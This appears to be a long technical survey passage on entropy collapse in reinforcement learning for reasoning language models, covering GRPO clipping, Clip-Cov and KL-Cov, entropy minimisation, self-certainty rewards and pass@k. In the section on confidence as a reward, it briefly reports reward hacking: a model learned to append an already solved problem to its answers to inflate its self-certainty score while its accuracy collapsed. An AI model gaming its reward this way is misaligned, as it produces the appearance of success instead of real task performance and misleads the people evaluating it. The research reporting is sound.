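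GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains both outcomes with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 99% when p is 0.5 and 8% when p is 0.01. Suppose a hard problem can be solved by only one approach, which the model uses in 5% of attempts and which works one time in five. About one group in 13 then contains a success. If training on easier problems reduces the use of that approach to 0.05% of attempts, only one group in 1,250 contains a success, and the model will probably never learn to solve the problem.

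In this example, the damage comes from losing a particular approach. Researchers usually track policy entropy instead, which is an average over all tokens and can fall for other reasons.

### Why entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived the cause of the fall in two steps. The first step is calculus. If a training update changes the logit of each token a by a small amount Δz(a), the entropy at that position changes by approximately

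−Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

where π(a) is the token's current probability and the covariance weights tokens by those probabilities. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so entropy falls when the logits that rise belong mostly to tokens that were already likely.

The second step connects the logits to the reward through the advantage A(a), which is how much better the outcome is with token a than on average. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, Δz(a) equals ηπ(a)A(a), where η is the learning rate. In a variant called natural policy gradient, it is ηA(a). With both algorithms, entropy tends to fall when likely tokens have high advantages and to rise when unlikely tokens do.

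For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.500 nats. If only the more likely token leads to a correct answer, the average reward is 0.8 and the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. The covariance is then 0.22, and a natural policy gradient step with η = 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.478. If only the less likely token leads to a correct answer, the covariance is −0.22 and the same step raises the entropy to 0.522.

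Most training resembles the first case, because a model's likely answers are more often right. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, and found that the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was highest at the start, when entropy fell fastest, and lower on hard problems, where likely answers are less reliably right.

Later measurements suggest that the formula describes well what a given change in logits does to entropy, but not which changes a given set of rewards will produce. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, applied the formula to logit changes measured between saved versions of a model. It correctly predicted the direction of the change in entropy in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7%. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used advantages in the formula instead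 and found only weak correlations with the change in entropy. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update according to its past gradients.

Jin and colleagues also tested how positive advantages affect entropy. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of every alternative. Because sampled tokens are usually already probable, this sharpens the distribution, while a negative advantage tends to flatten it. A model trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages ended with an entropy of 0.015 nats, compared with 0.88 nats for one trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages.

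### A law relating accuracy to entropy

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relationship between policy entropy H and accuracy R on test problems:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The coefficients a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(H) is the effective number of choices per token, under this law accuracy rises by a each time that number falls by one. At zero entropy only one choice remains, and accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a. With made-up values of 0.2 for a and 0.7 for b, accuracy is about 40% at 0.4 nats, 48% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. A run that has reached 0.1 nats could gain only two more points, however long it continued.

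The fit covers 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters: five from the Qwen2.5 family, three from Mistral, two from Llama, and DeepSeekMath 7B. The researchers trained them on math and code problems with automatically checked answers, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. The coefficients changed smoothly with model size, and three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve.

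A good fit doesn't show that falling entropy causes the plateau. During a run, accuracy rises and levels off while entropy falls and levels off, so a simple curve could relate them even if neither affected the other. With a and b fixed, the law gives higher accuracy at lower entropy, so a run that keeps its entropy high should score worse. Preserving entropy can help only if it changes the curve, and testing this requires an intervention. Cui and colleagues doubt that the law is universal, because other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models and with training data that the model had not generated itself.

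### Ways to keep entropy up

The oldest intervention is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training objective. The coefficient is hard to choose. In Cui and colleagues' tests, values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable without improving accuracy. With a different model, Jin and colleagues found that 0.001 slowed entropy collapse, while 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training. Cui and colleagues also found that a KL penalty stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.

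In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) use an adaptive entropy bonus, which requires choosing a target entropy in advance rather than a coefficient. In the version that Jin and colleagues describe, the bonus applies only while entropy is below the target. Its coefficient increases by a fixed amount after each step below the target and decreases after each step above it.

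Clipping was designed to keep training stable, but it also affects entropy. Developers often update a model several times on the same batch of answers, and the probabilities can drift far from those that produced the batch. To limit this drift, the algorithm ignores a token with a positive advantage once its probability exceeds 1.2 times the original value, and a token with a negative advantage once its probability drops below 0.8 times the original. A token that starts at 1% stops gaining at 1.2%, while a token that starts at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. The upper limit therefore holds back mainly unlikely tokens, whose growth would raise entropy. DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, raises the upper limit to 1.28 times the original probability.

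The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it keeps the probabilities of unlikely tokens from falling further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed both effects by switching off each limit separately, and concluded that the right limits can prevent collapse without any bonus or penalty. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern. Entropy rose during training when they set the upper limit to 1.28. Lowering the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72 deepened the collapse, and raising it to 0.88 made the collapse milder. With the standard limits, more updates per batch also reduced the final entropy, from 0.118 nats with one update to 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four.

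Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, act only on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. They score each token by multiplying how far its log-probability and its advantage are above their batch averages. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, this score averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02% of the batch from the tokens with high scores and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but penalises changes to their probabilities.

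| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with the upper limit at 1.28 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

These are Cui and colleagues' average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level at which it plateaued under GRPO. The 6.4-point gain for the larger model is some of the best evidence that preserving entropy can help. But when the researchers varied the strength of their methods, they found no relationship between the resulting entropy and accuracy.

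*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, describes a run that trained a model to act as an agent. After several other attempts to control entropy had failed, Clip-Cov limited it to a slow decline from about 0.73 to 0.64, which helped accuracy on the simpler questions.

Jin and colleagues propose a cruder method, which multiplies the training loss of every token with a positive advantage by a weight between 0 and 1. In one version, the weight rises by 0.05 when entropy is above a target of 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 when it is below. Two other versions raise the weight on a fixed schedule, regardless of entropy.

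### Accuracy with entropy held at its starting level

A model's accuracy can improve during reinforcement learning without a lasting fall in its entropy. Jin and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO on about 17,000 problems, using 16 attempts per problem and no KL penalty. Before training, the model's entropy was 0.366 nats, measured on its answers to 1,000 training problems. One run used this value as the target for an adaptive entropy bonus. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% without the bonus.

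In the other runs, low entropy did little harm to average accuracy either. All the runs in the table used four updates per batch. Mathematics accuracy is an average over five benchmarks, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The researchers sampled 64 answers per problem. Before training, the model scored 20.4% on mathematics and 3.6% on LiveCodeBench.

| Training method | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench |
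|---|---|---|---|
| Only advantages of zero or above | 0.015 | 42.3% | 10.9% |
| Entropy term added to the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 11.8% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% |
| Reweighted positive advantages, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 6.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 7.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 7.9% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 6.3% |
| Upper limit at 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 5.9% |
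| Only advantages of zero or below | 0.884 | 42.7% | 3.6% |

Final entropy varies by a factor of 60, but mathematics accuracy varies by only about three points, with the lowest scores at the two extremes. The second row is a method from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) that adds an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploratory reasoning. In these runs it slightly worsened the entropy collapse but had the second-highest mathematics score in the table. Jin and colleagues also ran a control for Clip-Cov that left out the same share of tokens but chose them at random from those with positive advantages. The control scored 44.9% on mathematics, so selecting tokens by covariance added almost nothing to accuracy.

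Entropy also predicted performance poorly when the researchers changed the training data. Two models, each trained on 616 problems, ended with nearly the same entropy (0.024 and 0.029 nats) but scored 45.1% and 41.2% on mathematics.

Jin and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between entropy and accuracy across the trained models. This measure is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks, and was 0.63 on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench. When they repeated the study with six trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation on IFEval was −0.83, so even a strong correlation could change sign between the two sets of models.

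The strong negative correlation on LiveCodeBench may partly reflect the sampling settings. The researchers used a temperature of 1 and no truncation, so a model with high entropy produced more unlikely tokens, and one wrong token can break a program. These settings may also help explain why KL-Cov gained two points over GRPO for Cui and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model but lost 1.5 points here. Cui and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.6 or always took the most likely token, which removes much of the disadvantage of high entropy. They also started from a different base model.

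Entropy collapse more clearly harmed calibration. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave correct answers a higher average log-probability per token than incorrect ones. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap, so the model became more confident in its wrong answers and its probabilities became less useful for telling which answers were right. Jin and colleagues compared four runs with entropy bonus coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where the negative value rewards low entropy. The more entropy a run lost, the more overconfident and poorly calibrated the model became.

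GRPO also narrowed the gap in the Llama model, and training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages left a wider gap than ordinary GRPO did. These results measure how well probability separates right answers from wrong ones, but not whether answers given with, for example, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### Evidence that early collapse hurts

He et al. reached a more favourable conclusion about preserving entropy. They trained two Skywork-OR1 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The starting models had already learned to reason at length from examples generated by the larger DeepSeek-R1. In ablations, which change one part of the training at a time, faster entropy collapse generally went with lower test accuracy. An adaptive entropy bonus or a suitable upper clipping limit slowed the collapse and improved accuracy. Larger batches and more attempts per problem hardly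 affected entropy.

They also found that making several updates per batch, or reusing old data, sped up the collapse and usually lowered accuracy. This comparison is harder to interpret because the later updates use answers from an outdated version of the model, which could lower accuracy by itself. Jin and colleagues found that the effect on accuracy depends on the model. Going from one update per batch to four raised Qwen's average mathematics score from 44.1% to 45.0% but lowered Llama's from 26.0% to 21.4%, although entropy fell in both models.

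The final Skywork recipe uses one update per batch and adaptive entropy control. It raised average accuracy on two AIME sets and LiveCodeBench from 57.8% to 72.8% for the larger model and from 43.6% to 57.5% for the smaller one. The recipe also includes careful data filtering and a length limit that grows in stages, so these gains cannot be attributed to entropy control alone. The ablations, which are better evidence, suggest that early entropy collapse can hurt models that already reason at length.

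### Methods ranked by entropy and by accuracy

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the same 8,000 problems and otherwise identical settings at each size. The methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy, 27.8%. KL-Cov preserved more entropy late in training but averaged 23.4%, barely above the untrained model's 23.1%. At 7 billion parameters, KL-Cov had the highest average, 35.7%. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its average was within half a percentage point of GRPO's at both sizes.

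Small differences in this comparison mean little because the researchers trained each model only once and the benchmarks include AIME sets of just 30 problems, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Clip-Cov's lead of about three points over GRPO at the smaller model size comes largely from solving six more problems across three small benchmarks. Chance could therefore change the ranking, but it does not easily explain how GTPO kept learning with almost no entropy.

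One run of a 7-billion-parameter model failed completely while using Clip-Cov, a method designed to preserve entropy. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. The model's responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every attempt failed, most groups of attempts had no difference in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely had any tokens to act on.

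Yu and colleagues explain the mismatch between entropy and accuracy by splitting whole-answer entropy according to whether the answer is right. If p is the probability of a right answer, total entropy is the sum of

- the entropy of the outcome itself, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)
- p times the entropy among right answers
- (1 − p) times the entropy among wrong answers.

Suppose a model is right half the time, with two equally likely right answers and eight equally likely wrong ones. Its total entropy is 2.08 nats. If training makes it right 95% of the time and changes nothing else, its total entropy falls to 0.96 nats, although both right answers remain equally likely. Another model with the same starting point might still be right only half the time after training, but with one right answer and two equally likely wrong ones. Its total entropy would be 1.04 nats, slightly higher than the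 first model's after training, even though it is less accurate and has lost a correct solution.

In the trained models, much of the remaining entropy was in failed attempts. Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same questions and found higher token entropy in the wrong ones for all 12 trained models, with a clear difference in 10. They also grouped valid right answers by solution strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies. The trained models kept 84% to 99.9% of the number they had before training. Models that kept more strategies tended to do better when given 64 attempts at a problem, but this comparison includes only five or six models at each size.

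Averaging entropy over tokens also hides the difference between most tokens, which only continue a line of reasoning, and the few that decide its direction. *Reasoning with Exploration* found higher entropy at words such as "first", "because" and "however", and when a model checks or corrects its own work. According to Yu and colleagues, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a small minority of high-entropy tokens act as forks in the reasoning and account for most of the gains from training. A model could lose entropy in its phrasing but keep it at these forks, or the reverse, and have the same policy entropy in both cases.

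### Which premise survives

Learning does require varied attempts, specifically attempts that earn different rewards. A group of attempts must include both successes and failures, so on hard problems the model must keep trying the rare approaches that work. It can do this with low token entropy, and the failed Clip-Cov run shows that high token entropy does not guarantee it.

RLVR makes successful attempts more likely by design. This usually lowers entropy, but changing the clipping limits can stop or reverse the decline.

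The weakest premise is that learning stalls because entropy has run out. KL-Cov's gains at 32 billion parameters and the Skywork ablations suggest that early entropy collapse limits some models. But Jin and colleagues found similar average accuracy across a wide range of entropies, and some training methods raise accuracy by deliberately lowering entropy. All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematics.

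## Gains in accuracy from lowering entropy

Entropy minimisation trains a language model only to be more certain of its own outputs, without using any information about which answers are correct. Several groups have tried this, and accuracy on some mathematics benchmarks rose by more than 20 percentage points, which is the strongest case against preserving entropy. In RLVR, entropy also falls, but as a side effect of rewarding correct answers.

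### When the most likely answer is right

The method relies on a reasonably capable model being more likely to be right when it is confident, an assumption that Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.5 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Sharpening the distribution moves probability to the most likely answer, so the model ends up right every time. If the right answer instead has probability 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.5, sharpening makes the model wrong every time.

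| Right answer's starting probability | Before | After squaring and rescaling | Fully sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (wrong answers at 0.3 and 0.2) | 50% | 66% | 100% |
| 0.3 (wrong answers at 0.5 and 0.2) | 30% | 24% | 0% |

Entropy is the same in both rows at every stage (1.03 nats, then 0.85, then zero), so measuring it does not show which case applies.

Over a whole benchmark, full sharpening changes accuracy from the average probability of a right answer to the share of questions whose most likely answer is right. Suppose the most likely answer is right on 40% of the questions, where it has a probability of 50%, and wrong on the other 60%, where the right answer has a probability of 30%. Sharpening then raises accuracy from 38% to 40%, because the 50-point gain on each question in the smaller group is large enough to offset the 30-point loss on each question in the larger one. A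 benchmark score can therefore rise even when the model no longer gives the right answer to most of the questions.

Majority voting, described earlier, has the same effect on final answers without changing the model. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses voting as a training signal in one run, rewarding each answer for matching the most common answer in its group. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the same score it reached when rewarded for matching the correct answers.

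### Confidence as the reward

Agarwal and colleagues tested three ways of minimising entropy. The first samples answers from the model and trains it to reduce the token entropy of those answers. The second uses reinforcement learning, with either the log-probability of the whole answer or the negative sum of its token entropies as the only reward. The third adjusts the logits at each step of generation without changing the parameters. On most mathematics and coding tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the reinforcement learning method matched or beat the same model trained with GRPO on 60,000 labelled examples.

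In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model for only ten steps on a single problem, a question about wind pressure on a sail. The training minimises the average token entropy of the model's own attempts at the problem. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks in mathematics, one in logic and one in programming.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
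| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (already trained with RLVR) | 49.3% | 44.5% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 53.0% to 78.8%. Its new average across benchmarks equals that of OpenReasoner-Zero-7B, which other developers trained with RLVR on 129,000 problems.

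These figures are peak results from an unstable procedure. Runs that differed only in their random seed could differ by a factor of two in average mathematics score, and Gao and colleagues chose their training temperature partly because it gave more variable results and so higher peaks. Accuracy also fell after about step 10, while entropy kept falling. The method is not entirely free of labels either, because they chose a training problem that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which requires knowing the answer.

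Zhao and colleagues reward a different measure of confidence, called self-certainty. At each token it is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's next-token distribution:

−(1/V) Σ log(V p)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p is the probability of each token and the sum runs over all of them. Self-certainty is zero when every token is equally likely. It weights all tokens equally, so it depends mostly on how improbable the model makes the many tokens it would hardly ever choose, while entropy depends mostly on the likely ones.

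Their method, Intuitor, replaces the usual reward in GRPO with the average self-certainty of an answer. The researchers trained each model on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared the results with those from GRPO that rewards correct answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 or, for the last two models, on the same family of problems.

| Model | Before | Intuitor | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
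| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B after SFT | 30.2% | 37.2% | 37.4% |

Intuitor also raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 9.3% to 15.3%, although the training contained no programming problems. Accuracy after GRPO was 8.5%. Intuitor did not show this advantage over GRPO on the larger Qwen2.5 models.

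Models can hack a reward for confidence, as they can other rewards. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a fixed copy of the base model, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its self-certainty score, but its accuracy collapsed. Computing self-certainty with the current model prevented this. Rewarding low entropy directly was less stable in their tests. Under this reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself, ended up printing one character over and over regardless of the prompt. A model can reach very low entropy by repeating itself, since each repetition makes the next more predictable.

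### Longer training and instruction-tuned models

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues examine how long such gains last. They show that, in a simplified model with one adjustable logit per token, following the gradient of self-certainty changes each logit in proportion to p − 1/V, where p is the token's probability and V is the vocabulary size. Logits rise for tokens with above-average probability and fall for those below it, whether or not the tokens lead to a right answer. The signal therefore can't correct a confident mistake, and entropy can only decrease.

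Several Qwen models were trained for 80 steps with three rewards: self-certainty, token entropy and the log-probability of the answer per token. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then declined. The table shows MATH500 accuracy with the self-certainty reward.

| Step | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
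| 40 | 52.6% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% |

The general base model ended worse than it started, the instruction-tuned model never improved, and only the model with extensive mathematical pretraining kept improving. With the other two rewards, training of Qwen2.5-3B collapsed within 40 steps. Cui and colleagues' law, under which accuracy peaks at zero entropy, does not hold for training without correct answers.

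The decline is not inevitable, since Zhao and colleagues reported stable accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B over two passes through the same 7,500 problems, with the same reward and KL penalty. It is unclear why the results differ, but Intuitor seems sensitive to its settings. Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt and lower the learning rate before they could train the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

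Much of the early gain came from the format of the answers. Only answers in the required format score, so Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH500 by both correctness and format.

| Step | Right, in the required format | Right, in either format | In the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

By step 20, the model scored on 28 more problems but did not solve any more of them, and by step 40 it solved 30 fewer than at the start. The paper gives 235 as the number of right answers at step 40, but that is the number of wrong answers.

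Before it was trained for certainty, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes found the right answer but kept checking it until it reached the token limit. The training made it use words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" less often and stop sooner. This may explain why, with the token entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500, where answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on the harder AIME 2025, where the limit was 20,480.

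*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* trains Qwen2.5-7B to minimise semantic entropy, which counts only disagreement in meaning. This raises the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 32.1% to 50.1%. However, Zhao and colleagues measured 49.7% without this training, using the benchmark's own prompt format. Most of the gain may therefore be ability that a better prompt would have revealed.

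Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on instruction-tuned models to their low starting entropy. To test this, they averaged the parameters of a base model (0.81 nats) and its instruction-tuned version (0.38 nats) in different proportions. Mixtures that started at 0.49 nats or above improved during training, while one at 0.44 barely did. However, mixing in more of the instruction-tuned model probably also improves the format of the answers, so either low entropy or good formatting could explain why there was nothing left to gain. Zhao and colleagues report an exception, a gain of four points for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct.

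### Random rewards and the Qwen family

Qwen's mathematics models also improve under rewards that carry no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward signals, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model. The Qwen model improved even when it was rewarded for answers that matched an incorrect majority vote.

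One explanation is that the clipping limits in GRPO cause training on random rewards to sharpen the model's output distribution. The upper limit does not restrict increases in the probabilities of tokens that are already very likely, but the lower limit still stops those probabilities from falling far, so under random rewards they rise on average. *Checking the Checkers* describes this as amplifying habits the model already has, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards acts mainly by changing entropy. But *Checking the Checkers* also cites researchers who calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter, and who see gains in strong models outside the Qwen family.

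Another explanation is that Qwen saw the test problems during pretraining. When given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Memorisation would make sharpening unusually effective, because a model's most probable answer is likely to be correct if it has memorised the answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's. *Reasoning or Memorization?* adds that base Qwen models score much lower with the official chat format, so part of any gain may come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt.

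*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the model's role by training two versions of OLMo-2-7B on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. One version is from the end of main pretraining, and the other is from 5 billion tokens later. The outcomes differ, so luck in which answers received a reward cannot fully explain the results.

Qwen's mathematics models can also improve when training raises entropy. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang tries to explain an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 27.4 points on MATH500 from an entropy bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers. If raising entropy, lowering it and rewarding at random all produce gains above 20 points, a gain on these models is weak evidence about the effect of entropy.

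The better evidence for confidence as a signal comes from other models. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, while self-certainty improved it. OLMo-2 gained seven points from self-certainty, nearly as much as it gained from correct answers. Its training data are public, so anyone can check them for test problems. A later version of Gao and colleagues' work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, pretrains a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data cleared of test problems and still reports substantial gains. Agarwal and colleagues found smaller gains for Llama-3.1-8B than for Qwen, and none on a task that required reasoning about individual people's values, where a model's confidence is a poor guide to quality.

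### Sharpening without training

A system can also favour confident answers while it generates them. Agarwal and colleagues' third method, which adjusts the logits, let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model match or beat GPT-4o and other commercial models of 2024 on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. The method used about a third as much computation as majority voting.

Sharpening each token is different from sharpening whole answers. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly among three continuations, and after B there is only one. The answer starting with B is then the most likely, at 40%, while each answer starting with A has a probability of 20%. A temperature of 0.5 at every token lowers B's share to 31%, but squaring the probabilities of whole answers and renormalizing raises it to 57%. If the three continuations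 of A all reach the same final result, a majority vote over many samples would choose that result instead. Sharpening whole answers is harder because it depends on how each first token's probability divides among later tokens, which that probability alone does not determine.

*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples two, four or eight candidate continuations at each reasoning step and continues from the one with the highest average self-certainty. The paper tests it on instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. On MATH500, the method beat always choosing the most likely token, and in several comparisons it matched or beat majority voting with a similar number of tokens. On school-level problems translated into Danish, it raised one model's accuracy up to fourfold.

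Sampling 16 candidates for only the first three steps produced most of the gain, and correct solutions already had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones at the start. These models were instruction-tuned, the type that lost accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' training runs. The results probably differ partly because selection leaves the parameters unchanged, so a confident mistake on one question does not make the model more confident on the next.

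## One reliable answer or many different attempts

Sharpening mostly improved pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. For a system that can try a problem many times, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, may matter more. Researchers call the average pass@k over a set of problems coverage, because it is the expected share of problems solved in k attempts. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering coverage. Researchers therefore usually compare the two when asking whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

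Drawing k answers and checking whether any is correct gives a noisy estimate, since the result for each problem is just 0 or 1. The standard method draws a larger number of answers, n, counts the c correct ones, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, for example, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 67%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

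Which of two models solves more problems can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose model A solves 70% of problems with probability 0.95 per attempt and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem with probability 0.3 per attempt. With one attempt, A solves 66.5% of problems on average and B solves 30%. With four independent attempts, A solves about 70% and B about 76%.

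| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 51% |
| 4 | 70% | 76% |
| 16 | 70% | over 99% |

Model A is more than twice as accurate on the first attempt, but extra attempts hardly help it because nearly all its failures are on problems it never solves.

### Base models that overtake

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this kind of crossing between RLVR models and their base models.

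| Field | Starting models | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Most of the mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. The researchers typically sampled 128 to 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95.

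The RLVR models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, two other RLVR models led by nearly 30 points with one attempt but still fell behind as attempts increased. The same pattern appeared on programming and image problems.

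Yue and colleagues also tracked Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems. The table shows its scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4. On MATH500, coverage (pass@256) rose from 96.2% to 97.2% in the first 150 steps, then fell to 95.4% by step 450.

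The paper claims more broadly that an RLVR model stays within the abilities of its base model, based partly on which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the RLVR model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the RLVR model failed four that the base model solved and solved one that the base model didn't.

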